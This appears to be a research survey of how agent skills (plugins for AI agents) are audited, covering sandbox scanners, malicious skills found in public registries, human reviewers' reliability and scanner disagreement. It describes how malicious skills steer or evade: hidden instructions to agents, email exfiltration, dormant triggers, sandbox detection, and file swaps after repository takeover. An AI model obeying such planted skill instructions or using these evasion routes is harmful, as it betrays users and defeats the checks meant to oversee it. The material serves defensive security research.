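Running a skill in a sandbox makes it harder to escape detection by rewriting the skill. *SkillSentry* describes a scanner that combines reading with sandbox runs, and tests it on four sets of malicious skills that had new wording or code but the same harmful effect. The scanner caught 76% to 100% of each set, while Cisco's model-assisted scanner caught 28% to 98%. Skill Vetter, which has a language model read the whole skill, caught at most 22%, although it had caught about 97% or more on two ordinary benchmarks.

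A log still needs interpretation, because a legitimate skill that searches a paid database also reads a key and sends it somewhere. *SkillSentry* runs the same task with and without the skill, both in an ordinary environment and in one that contains bait the task doesn't need. An action counts against the skill only if it succeeded, happened only when the skill was on, and went beyond the advertised purpose. One skill was advertised as asking before it deleted temporary files. When the scanner put bait files in the folder and never gave permission, the skill deleted them anyway. Skill Vetter had relied on the advertised behavior and passed the skill.

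### How much running a skill adds

Truong-Le and colleagues gave the same auditing system different kinds of evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

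Sandbox evidence reduced both kinds of error. Static findings alone made the system so cautious that it missed almost two-thirds of the malicious skills.

Some of the improvement may come from Claude Opus 4.8's judgment of the skills rather than from running them. Opus operated the skills in the sandbox, with instructions to skip dangerous steps and record why, and a different model, Qwen3.5 122B, gave the verdict. The "sandbox evidence" therefore included Opus's opinion of what it had read as well as recorded events. Truong-Le and colleagues gave less weight to Opus's unsupported statements than to observed actions, but they did not test how much each contributed.

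### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues used sandbox runs to find malicious skills in two public directories. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, using text rules for code and both text rules and GPT-5.2 for instructions. This left 4,287 candidates, and they ran each one in the sandbox several times, with a 60-second limit.

Of these, 762 triggered at least one runtime warning, for example by sending the fake keys to an outside address, contacting a site that their documentation didn't mention, unpacking hidden code, or unexpectedly using administrator powers. Two researchers independently examined the logs and code of all 762 and compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They confirmed 157 skills as malicious, counting a skill only if both rated it at least "probable".

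Only about one in five skills with a runtime warning was therefore confirmed. Most of the others were harmless tools that do unusual things for good reason, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The directories later removed all 157 confirmed skills, which supports the labels. But 85 of the 157 came from one publisher using a template, so the confirmed skills are much less varied than their number suggests.

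The first filter may have missed many malicious skills. It passed 94,093 skills, and the researchers ran only a small sample of them to obtain 150 harmless examples for a later test. Even if a random sample of 150 contained no malicious skills, there could still be about 1,900 in the full set of 94,093.

The pipeline had a precision of 99.6% in that later test, but the test was very easy. Its malicious examples came from the 157 skills the pipeline had already confirmed, and its harmless examples from skills the first filter had already passed.

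The sandbox stage also missed some attacks. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% to be attacks that needed more than one session to work. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The remaining 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds, and the researchers call these skills "dormant malware" in an appendix.

If that description is right, the study missed about 3,900 malicious candidates and confirmed only 4% of the malicious ones. If only the 1.9% were malicious, it missed about 80 and confirmed two-thirds. Ordinary programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions, so an unfired trigger alone is weak evidence of malice. The study's count of 157 confirmed cases is best read as a minimum.

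### Behaviour that never appears

Running a component in a sandbox reveals only the behavior triggered during that run. Among the skills Liu and colleagues studied, one downloaded a second program only if it had administrator privileges, appeared to be on a company's live system, and was running outside working hours. Other attacks start only on a certain date or after a particular user action, or stay inactive if they detect a sandbox.

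Longer runs help expose delayed malicious behavior, but an auditor usually needs to know which conditions to create in the sandbox. When *SkillSentry* ran skills without first reading their source, it raised no false alarms but caught only 8% of the malicious skills on one benchmark and 4% on another. When it used the source to guide the runs, it caught 96% and 95%. The unguided figures may come from only about 25 malicious skills per benchmark, which would fit the reported percentages, but the difference is too large to be chance.

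The sandbox also depends on a model reading the source, so the scanner may never test a suspicious path that the model overlooks. When the model identifies a path but the scanner can't trigger it, *SkillSentry* reports the result as unresolved rather than safe.

On a sample of 200 skills, guided runs took about two minutes and used 188,000 input tokens per skill, compared with 51 seconds and 9,000 tokens for Cisco's model-assisted scanner.

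### Attacks that leave no system trace

Some written instructions have effects that a sandbox can record. Liu and colleagues found an email skill that told the agent to send hidden copies of messages to an attacker. A run would reveal this if the sandbox had a test email account and the task involved sending a message.

An instruction to praise one company's products, or to leave a risk out of a summary, may change only the agent's answer. The files, processes and network traffic could look the same as those of an honest skill.

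This is why Guo and colleagues relied mostly on GPT-5.4-mini to confirm MalSkillBench's attacks in instructions, whereas attacks in code left a median of seven matching pieces of recorded evidence per skill. An expected phrase in the agent's answer could also confirm an attack in instructions, even without GPT-5.4-mini's agreement. A refusal by the agent counted as confirmation too, so the label depended on both the model running the skill and the model judging it.

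The process confirmed 94.5% of the generated attacks in code but only 75.8% of those in instructions. It confirmed 62.5% of the attacks that hid instructions in comments or invisible characters. Guo and colleagues think hidden instructions are less likely to influence the agent, but the rate would also be lower if the judge missed subtle changes in the agent's answers.

Models may therefore affect sandbox results by choosing the test tasks, operating the component and interpreting the outcome. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) does not let the model that runs a skill judge whether the skill is malicious. This stops a manipulated agent from clearing the skill that manipulated it, but the agent's choices still determine which actions are logged.

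### Comparing declared and inferred behaviour

*Trust No Skill*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a method that compares what a skill claims to do with "what it does". The method uses fixed rules and a language model to infer the skill's behaviour from its code and instructions, without running it, so its evidence belongs with the reading methods in earlier sections.

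*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compares each skill's declared behaviour with its inferred behaviour, sorting both into 29 capabilities, such as reading credentials or sending data over the network. Of 49,943 skills in OpenClaw's registry, 80% had at least one difference between the two. A classifier attributed 81.1% of the differences it labelled to carelessness and 18.9% to hostile intent, but people did not validate those labels.

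Since most skills have a mismatch, a mismatch alone is poor evidence of malice. Wu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 each skill and the results of the comparison, and had it judge whether the skill was malicious. Fixed rules overrode a "safe" verdict when the evidence of danger was strong. They tested this method on 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills.

| Method | Recall, all malicious skills | Recall, 44 real malicious skills | False positive rate |
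|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour comparison | 93% | 64% | 2.2% |
| Same model, one reading | 69% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Cisco's rules | 35% | 39% | 18.1% |

The comparison detected far more malicious skills than the same model did alone, and raised eight more false alarms. But recall was much lower on the 44 real malicious skills, which came from the 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed, than on the 360 that the researchers generated themselves using published attack methods. With only 44 real skills, the true recall on similar skills could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 76%.

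The method also doesn't record where a skill sends data, so, like taint analysis, it has trouble telling legitimate use of a key from theft. A sandbox log would include the address if the run reached that step.

### What can change after approval

An approval covers the files that the auditor examined, but a skill may fetch others later. In Liu and colleagues' study, 118 of the 157 malicious skills downloaded and ran code from elsewhere. Whoever controls the download address can change the code there without changing the skill, so finding one download harmless would be weak evidence that the next one is safe.

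Authors also update the skills themselves. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that 43% of the skills in its collection had received a new version within six months. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found version information on only one of the marketplaces it covered, ClawHub. On the others, users may have no easy way to tell whether an audit result applies to the files they are about to install.

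A newer version isn't necessarily safer, even when its author meant to improve security. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that changes made for security reasons rarely reduced the risk its researchers could observe.

Control of a skill can also pass to someone else. Many marketplaces link to files on the code-hosting site GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found 121 skills whose links led to seven repositories that a stranger could have taken over. Skills.sh listed 77 of the skills and SkillsDirectory listed the other 44. An attacker who took over a repository could have replaced the files behind its listings, including any that a scanner had already approved.

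The skills that Skills.sh listed had a median of 25 downloads, but the most popular had 2,032. The researchers checked only repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, so they may have missed others that could be taken over. They blocked takeovers of the seven repositories and reported the problem to the marketplaces. ClawHub is less exposed because it distributes its own copies of skills.

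### Version pinning and re-scanning

Version pinning ties an approval to one exact set of files. When an auditor approves a skill, the software calculates a hash, a short code that identifies the files' exact contents. Before loading the skill, the software calculates the hash again and stops if the two differ. This would block both an unannounced update and a replacement after a takeover, provided the approved hash is stored somewhere the attacker can't change.

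*SkillLifeBench* (2026) tested what happens when someone replaces a skill after approval. Across 231 matched pairs of runs with small language models, the replacements added 161 harmful outcomes. A hash check excluded the replaced versions.

A hash covers only the files used to calculate it. If an approved script downloads another program each time it runs, the script's hash stays the same when that program changes. The skill would need to include the program among its hashed files, or check each download against the approved program's hash. A remote MCP server is harder to pin, because its operator can change the code without sending new files to the user. Comparing the server's tool descriptions with the approved copies would reveal a change in wording, but not a change in the code.

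Pinning can also preserve old flaws. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* found 1,555 skills, 3.2% of its collection, that relied on a version of other software with a publicly known vulnerability. Only 14.6% of the vulnerable versions that skill authors had pinned were the newest available at publication, compared with 43.1% of pinned versions without a known flaw. A user who pins such a skill keeps the flaw until someone approves a replacement.

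Registries therefore need to scan each new version before it replaces the approved one. Comparing hashes takes little compute, so they can do it often and repeat the full audit only when the files change. Unchanged files still need occasional re-scanning because flaws in them can become public later. In 78.3% of the vulnerable cases, the flaw was already public when the skill appeared, so a check at publication could have found it. In the rest, the flaw became public afterward, so only a later scan could have matched it to a known vulnerability.

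## Human reviewers: what they find and how often they agree

Many of the figures in the earlier sections depend on human judgement. People confirmed the 157 malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' sandbox study, and people decided which of Anthropic's findings were valid. Relying on these judgements assumes that a careful reviewer will notice a serious flaw and that a second will agree. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly on ordinary code.

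### What people find without help

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The instructions didn't mention security. For 80 participants, the change contained an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. For the other 66, the code accepted negative numbers, which a user could enter to gain an unfair benefit.

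Of the 80 participants, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the missing check. The fix is much the same for both flaws, because the program only has to check what the user typed. Familiarity probably explains the difference. Programmers learn about SQL injection from textbooks, and the participants who found it often called it common or easy to notice. Few reviewers can have that much practice with malicious sentences in a SKILL.md file, so people who review skills may perform more like the second group.

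The researchers then told all participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without giving its type or location, and asked those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the missing check. The other 60 people, 41% of all participants, missed the flaw even after the warning. Eight of those who overlooked the missing check said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

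Reviewers may have made some of the later finds because they looked twice, not because they were warned. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, avoided this problem by giving different people different instructions. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java with two planted flaws. The program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when an error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

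| Flaw | No mention of security | Told to look for security flaws | Told to look, and given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | 35 of 76 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 48 of 76 (63%) |

The paper reports that people who received a security instruction were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. They found 54% of the planted flaws, about four and a half times the 12% found by people who didn't receive the instruction.

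A one-sentence instruction accounted for most of that difference, and the checklists added almost nothing. One checklist had 22 questions, including one for each planted flaw, and the other had seven, all relevant to the code. Even with the shorter checklist, 22 of 41 people missed the logged password.

People reviewing code seem not to look for security flaws unless asked to. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source browser project, concerned potential security flaws. In the 2022 experiment, a few participants said that finding such flaws wasn't their job, and one wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." A reviewer at any stage of a multi-stage audit could make the same assumption, since there is always another assessment.

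Reviewers still miss vulnerabilities when directly asked to look for them. In an older experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, 30 hired developers reviewed the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. The developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Scanners face the same trade-off. The pattern suggests that reviewers differ in how readily they report a possible flaw as well as in skill.

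### Experience and code size

People with longer careers as professional developers did not find significantly more flaws in either of the two experiments by Braz and colleagues, once the researchers had accounted for other differences. Each experiment had about 150 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Specific habits mattered more. People who said they actively think about vulnerabilities while writing code were more likely to find the flaws in the 2021 experiment and the logged password in 2022. Frequent code reviewers also did better in 2021. The only person who noticed the logged password without being told to consider security worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. A registry hiring reviewers might therefore learn more by asking how many malicious skills candidates have read than how long they have programmed.

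The evidence on code size is weaker. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 defects in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024). Most were general quality problems, such as duplicated code or misleading comments, and some were logic errors. The odds that a reviewer found a given defect were about 87% lower in a text-processing program of more than 400 lines than in a maze generator of under 170 lines. But the programs differed in more than length, and the difference for another long program was not statistically significant.

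Time may be part of the explanation, since people who spent longer on the review in the 2022 experiment were more likely to find the logged password. Someone reviewing skills in bulk, at ten minutes each, would have less time for a whole skill, including its scripts and reference files, than a careful reading of 160 lines might need.

Large projects are harder to study because nobody knows how many flaws they contain. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 code reviews that caught a security defect in the operating system Chromium OS with 239 defects that reviewers missed. The researchers found the first group by searching 404,878 reviews for keywords, and the second through bug reports. These counts can't show what share of defects reviewers catch, because the two groups were collected differently and neither includes defects that nobody has discovered.

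Studies of whole projects also conflict. Braz and colleagues cite a study that linked code review with fewer security bugs across more than 3,000 open-source projects. They also cite a study of Chromium that contradicted earlier findings that more reviews and more reviewers improve security.

### How consistently experts rate severity

Even when reviewers agree that a flaw exists, they often disagree about how serious it is. Many organisations rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10. The scorer answers eight questions, such as whether the attack needs a victim to do something, and a formula turns the answers into the score. The scores fall into bands from "none" to "critical".

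Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users score common types of vulnerability. In one case, an attacker stores malicious code on a web page, and it runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. According to the official documentation, this attack requires the victim to do something, because visiting the page counts as an action, and 58% of the scorers agreed.

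Scorers also judged whether each flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. For every vulnerability tested on this question, about 60% said no and 40% said yes. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

Scorers also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different severity band. Some of those moves may be small, because a change in score from 6.9 to 7.0 turns a medium vulnerability into a high one.

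Years of using CVSS made no difference to accuracy here either. Scorers who consulted the official documentation while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of the sample had never read it. The personal factors the researchers measured explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the problem is mostly CVSS's unclear questions.

Two groups of people would also disagree about many of the findings in Garrity's comparison of Claude's severity ratings with those of software maintainers. But in the study by Wunder and colleagues, 27 of the repeat ratings were higher and 24 were lower, so inconsistency of this kind would not explain why Claude's ratings were so much higher overall.

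### Three votes on each finding

Reviewers can disagree about whether a finding is real, and published precision figures usually don't show how often they did. Mecca and colleagues are unusually open about this. In their test on 130 probably harmless skills, three reviewers from a pool of four independently judged each of the 87 findings. Three reviewers later used the same voting procedure on 100 findings from popular skills on skills.sh.

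| Reviewers who confirmed the finding | Skills classed as normal | Popular skills |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | 68 |
| Two | 24 | 16 |
| One | 11 | 13 |
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 87 | 100 |

In the first set, the three reviewers were unanimous on 52 findings and split on 35. The 85% precision that Mecca and colleagues report is based on a majority vote. With the same votes, precision would have been 57% if all three reviewers had to confirm a finding, and 98% if only one did.

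The choice of voting rule therefore matters more than sample size. With 87 findings, the usual 95% confidence interval around 85% runs from about 76% to 91%, much narrower than the range of 57% to 98% across voting rules.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more raters. Two reviewers chosen at random agreed on 73% of the 87 findings. But about 80% of all votes were confirmations, and two people voting at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.16. Random voting would have split the reviewers on about 42 findings, close to the actual 35. For the 100 findings from popular skills, kappa was about 0.31.

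Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the cases fall in one category, so a low value doesn't mean that the reviewers were careless. They saw only findings that a capable scanner had already selected, and they might have agreed much better on a mix that included obviously harmless passages. Still, on this material, one reviewer's opinion was a poor predictor of another's.

Much of the disagreement seems to have been about what to assume. Reviewers confirmed 32 of the 34 findings about credentials and excessive privileges, but only 11 of the 17 about misuse of tools. The rejected ones often concerned choices that look risky in isolation, such as deleting files at the user's request. Among the popular skills, most of the rejected findings depended on an attacker controlling some input or dependency, with no evidence in the skill that one could. Oliveira and Fiser had the same difficulty with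 MCP servers.

A vote can't settle that kind of question, and sometimes even a test gives no single answer. Mecca and colleagues attacked five of the flagged skills in a container, running the agent on six models for each skill. The attacks worked in 13 of 30 runs. They failed against one skill with every model and worked against another with five of the six. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a skill like the second is vulnerable if they have different agents in mind.

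Any precision figure based on human review should therefore come with the number of reviewers, the voting rule and the votes themselves. Without them, readers can't tell whether a scanner with 85% precision in one study is better than a scanner with 60% in another. In the first set of votes, a single reviewer would have confirmed about 80% of the findings on average, but a strict reviewer could have confirmed far fewer and a lenient one far more. Liu and colleagues required both reviewers to agree, which is stricter than requiring a majority of three. Xiong and Zhang resolved disagreements about their ClawHub labels by discussion, which produces one answer per skill but can hide how uncertain that answer was.

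A scanner's recall also depends on who labels the test set. If two reviewers disagree about which skills are bad, the scanner has a separate recall figure for each reviewer.

### Reviewing code with an AI's comments

The reviewers who voted on those findings had already seen the model's claims, and they might have voted differently if they had first read the skills without its report. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises decades of research on how people use automated advice. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't mention it. In a security audit, a reviewer could make the first kind of error by confirming a false alarm and the second by approving a malicious component that the scanner passed.

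Tufano and colleagues ran one of the few controlled experiments comparing code review with and without an AI's comments. Their 29 participants, nearly all of them working developers, completed 72 reviews of the small programs described above. In a third of the reviews, they had no help. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4 that they could edit. In the rest, they started from a list of all the planted defects, which the researchers had written but presented as an AI's work.

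| Result | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete list of defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported per review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines with comments, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers had almost the same odds of finding a planted defect with GPT-4's comments as without them. But the experiment was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to double, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

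GPT-4's reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted defects, and people who edited those reviews ended up with a median of 50%. If they had kept everything GPT-4 found and caught half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. That estimate is too high, because the defects GPT-4 missed were probably harder than average, though one of them wasn't obscure. The program used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

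GPT-4's comments seem to have drawn reviewers' attention to particular places. Reviewers who had the comments covered fewer lines between them and tended to comment on the same ones. On average, they kept 7.1 of the 8.8 issues GPT-4 had listed and added about 4.7 of their own, while reviewers working alone found 7.7. Some of that drop is to be expected, because GPT-4 had already listed issues they would have found anyway.

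Most of the additional issues GPT-4 raised were minor. On a scale from 1 to 3, two developers who had not taken part rated the additional issues 1.6 on average and the planted defects 2.2. These ratings are rough because the two developers agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.3 even after partial credit for near agreement.

When the AI's list was complete and correct, the developers reviewing it kept practically all of it and benefited from it. The quality of the result depended mostly on the AI's list and only a little on what the developers added.

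The experiment is a limited guide to security audits because most of the defects were not security flaws, nobody was trying to hide them, and current models are far better than the GPT-4 of 2024. A better model would leave fewer defects for people to overlook. It might also make people less inclined to search for the rest, but the experiment can't show that because its one perfect list already included every planted defect.

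The experiment also doesn't show how people react to a report with no findings, because every AI review in it contained comments. Those comments always gave reviewers some reason to look at the code, which an empty report would not. If comments draw attention away from the other lines, an empty report could plausibly reduce attention to the whole component, and the research on errors of omission suggests the same. But reviewers might also treat an empty report as no information and search as they would have without it.

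### Trust and distrust

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment outside security in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and people with more favourable attitudes toward AI corrected fewer wrong suggestions. An audit tool that lets reviewers approve with one click but asks for a written reason to object also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

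People writing code with an AI also tend not to check it for security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions of developers working with a coding assistant. Only two developers caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out. One noticed that any user could edit anyone else's profile, and the other asked the assistant whether there was anything else to worry about. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

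Studies disagree on whether AI help makes code less secure. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites one with 47 participants in which people using an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet considered it more secure. It cites another with 58 participants that found only marginal differences. Both studies concern people writing code, who have asked for the AI's output and want it to work. A registry reviewer has less reason to hope that a stranger's skill is safe.

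Other people trust AI too little. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose the better of two repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities. The researchers then told them that a person had written one repair and an AI the other, although two AI models had written all of them. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the repair they now believed a person had written, and a few admitted that this was their reason.

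These results are compatible. In the labelling experiment, people had to do extra work to disagree with the AI, while in Iannone and colleagues' experiment, switching repairs took one click. Iannone and colleagues' participants had also studied both repairs before they learned who had supposedly written them, so they already had their own opinion, which a reviewer who starts from an AI's verdict may never form.

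### Time spent on false alarms

Checking an AI's comments takes time even when they are right. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers given comments took about as long as those without them, even when the comments listed every defect, because they still had to understand each one and compare it with the code. The researchers timed whole reviews, so their results don't show how much time reviewers spent on wrong comments.

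Reports vary widely on how often AI tools raise false alarms in practice. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites a study in which 17 professional developers used an AI security tool on their companies' code and found only 18% of its alerts useful without significant problems. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at another company marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved.

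The two figures measure different things. The first tool looked for vulnerabilities, while the second commented on code in general, where a suggestion can be worth accepting even if nothing is badly wrong. "Resolved" also means that a developer dealt with the comment, which is weaker evidence than a judgement that the comment was correct. Both studies used models that are now old.

In the invented registry from the first section, 95 of the auditor's 135 flags were wrong. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flag would need about 22 hours, 16 of them on harmless skills. The reviewer may come to expect false alarms, as developers do with noisy static analysis tools.

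A tool with few false alarms creates the opposite temptation, which is to approve findings without reading them. If 94% of the findings in a queue are valid, as with the Anthropic findings that outside firms had reviewed, a person who approved every one unread would be right 94% of the time. Their speed and their rate of agreement with the model would also look excellent.

### When people correct the model

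Human reviewers can remove a large share of an auditor's false alarms. In both Liu and colleagues' sandbox study and Oliveira and Fiser's search of MCP servers, reviewers rejected 79% of what they were given. These reviewers had a specific question and a good way to answer it.

The reviewers rejected many flags, which shows that they weren't simply approving the list, though it doesn't prove that they were right each time.

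The quality of the evidence probably matters a great deal. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check a log entry showing that a script sent a fake password to an unknown address, or confirm that a quoted line exists. A paragraph about why a permission might be dangerous is much harder to check, and the reviewer may accept it because it sounds knowledgeable.

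*Trusting the Tool* also cites research showing that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Tufano and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing code reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own.

Developers may not like having to decide before they see the AI's review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two versions of an AI reviewer with developers at the company WirelessCar. One presented its review at the start, and the other waited for questions. The developers mostly preferred to have the review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Deciding first also requires reading the whole component, which eliminates most of the time savings that registries hope for. It might suit only the components with the most access or the most users.

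Human reviewers who see only flagged skills can't correct misses among the unflagged ones, so they can't raise recall. They lower it whenever they dismiss a correct flag. The same is true of a model that triages static warnings.

Reviewing a random sample of the skills that passed would help, but only to the extent that reviewers notice the problems. The 2.1% limit on missed threats in Pandey and colleagues' sample of benign listings assumes that reviewers never overlook one. If they notice only 60% of threats, roughly what the better groups achieved on MD5 in the 2022 experiment, the limit rises to about 3.5%, and the pipeline's recall could be as low as 60% instead of 71%. Reviewers who know that a skill has already passed may notice even less.

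A registry could measure how much its auditing model's verdicts influence its own reviewers. It could take skills with planted attacks that the model had wrongly passed, mix them with harmless skills that had also passed, and put them all in the reviewers' normal queue. Only half of the reviewers would see the model's clean verdict. The difference between the two groups' catch rates would show how much the verdict influenced them, and the catch rate among those who saw it would show how often people correct the model's misses in practice.

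## Disagreement among the scanners used by skill registries

ClawHub runs several scanners on every skill. When OpenClaw compared their results in June 2026, it found very little overlap in the skills they flagged. It had expected them to mostly agree, as they would if they all reliably measured the same thing. The directory skills.sh also shows verdicts from several scanners, and these often conflict. A user who sees one warning beside two passes needs to know whether the warning is a mistake or a problem the other scanners can't detect.

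### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Koc and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. At least one of ClawHub's three scanners flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills. Of those flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,043 |
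| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 |
| Static analysis only | 805 |
| All three | 468 |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 |

The 81.9% mostly reflects how often SkillSpector flags skills. It flagged 48.7% of the registry, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for static analysis. The other two flagged only 9,073 skills between them, so even if SkillSpector had also flagged every one of those, most of its 32,856 flags would have had no match.

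Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero for every pair of scanners. But unequal flag rates limit how high kappa can go, so the table below compares each published value with the highest possible at the scanners' actual flag rates.

| Pair | Skills both flagged | Expected by chance | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | about 2,160 | 0.082 | 0.14 |
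| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | about 2,550 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | about 340 | 0.054 | 0.91 |

SkillSpector's kappas with the other two scanners would have been low whichever skills it flagged, because it flags about half of all skills and they each flag fewer than one in twelve. The result for VirusTotal and static analysis is more informative because they flag skills at similar rates and could have agreed almost perfectly, yet they had only 586 flags in common. They agreed on 87% of all skills, but nearly all of those were skills neither had flagged.

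The low kappas on ClawHub reflect many disagreements, whereas those in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, came from a few disagreements about rare cases. On ClawHub, VirusTotal and static analysis disagreed on 8,487 skills. Still, every pair of scanners flagged more of the same skills than chance would produce, so the scanners were responding to some of the same things.

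### Malware evidence and risk advisories

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they examine different things. They support this by comparing the scanners' flags with the final verdict from ClawScan, the language-model stage that weighs the scanners' results.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
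|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious skills, while SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious ones. This fits their different purposes, since a skill with no harmful files can still have excessive authority or disclose too little about what it does. For example, a known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku devices. It does what it advertises, but it also accepts commands through Telegram without making this clear or properly controlling who can send them. ClawScan rated the skill suspicious, and Koc and colleagues see no malice in it.

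ClawHub treats SkillSpector's findings as advice and doesn't automatically block a skill because of them. OpenClaw's current audit guide also separates a skill's risk level, which describes how much power it has, from its audit status, which indicates how users should respond. For example, a skill that publishes posts from a user's account can have a medium risk level and still be legitimate.

Some of SkillSpector's categories also distinguish suspicious skills from clean ones much better than others do. Data exfiltration findings appeared on 2.9% of clean skills (1,196) and 3.9% of suspicious ones (996). Koc and colleagues explain that many legitimate skills openly send data somewhere. Findings of dangerous code execution were more useful, appearing on 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

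The split between malware evidence and risk advisories is probably real, but the table may overstate it. ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it makes its own judgment, so VirusTotal's high rate among malicious skills may partly reflect ClawScan's reliance on VirusTotal.

SkillSpector's 6.8% may also be misleading, because Koc and colleagues count a missing result as "not flagged" and their description suggests that SkillSpector had no usable result for many of the malicious skills. That would help explain why it found nearly all the planted attacks in Mecca and colleagues' test.

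Some of VirusTotal's flags may also come from a language model rather than antivirus engines. When OpenClaw announced the partnership in February, the service included Code Insight, in which Google's Gemini model reads the whole skill and describes what it does. Holzbauer and colleagues found that, in March, VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the 12,213 ClawHub skills for which they had its results. Antivirus engines alone would be unlikely to flag so many, especially since VirusTotal flagged only 4 of 4,000 popular skills in MalSkillBench. By the end of May, the flag rate across the registry was 7.7%. The mix of skills had changed, and the way ClawHub turned VirusTotal's output into a flag may have changed too.

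### ClawHub's scanners compared with human judgement

Comparing scanners with one another can't show which is right. Xiong and Zhang therefore compared three ClawHub scanners (static analysis, VirusTotal and one based on a language model) with the human labels described in the first section. All three scanners gave a clear result for 61,990 of the skills listed in June, and they disagreed on 23,702 of those.

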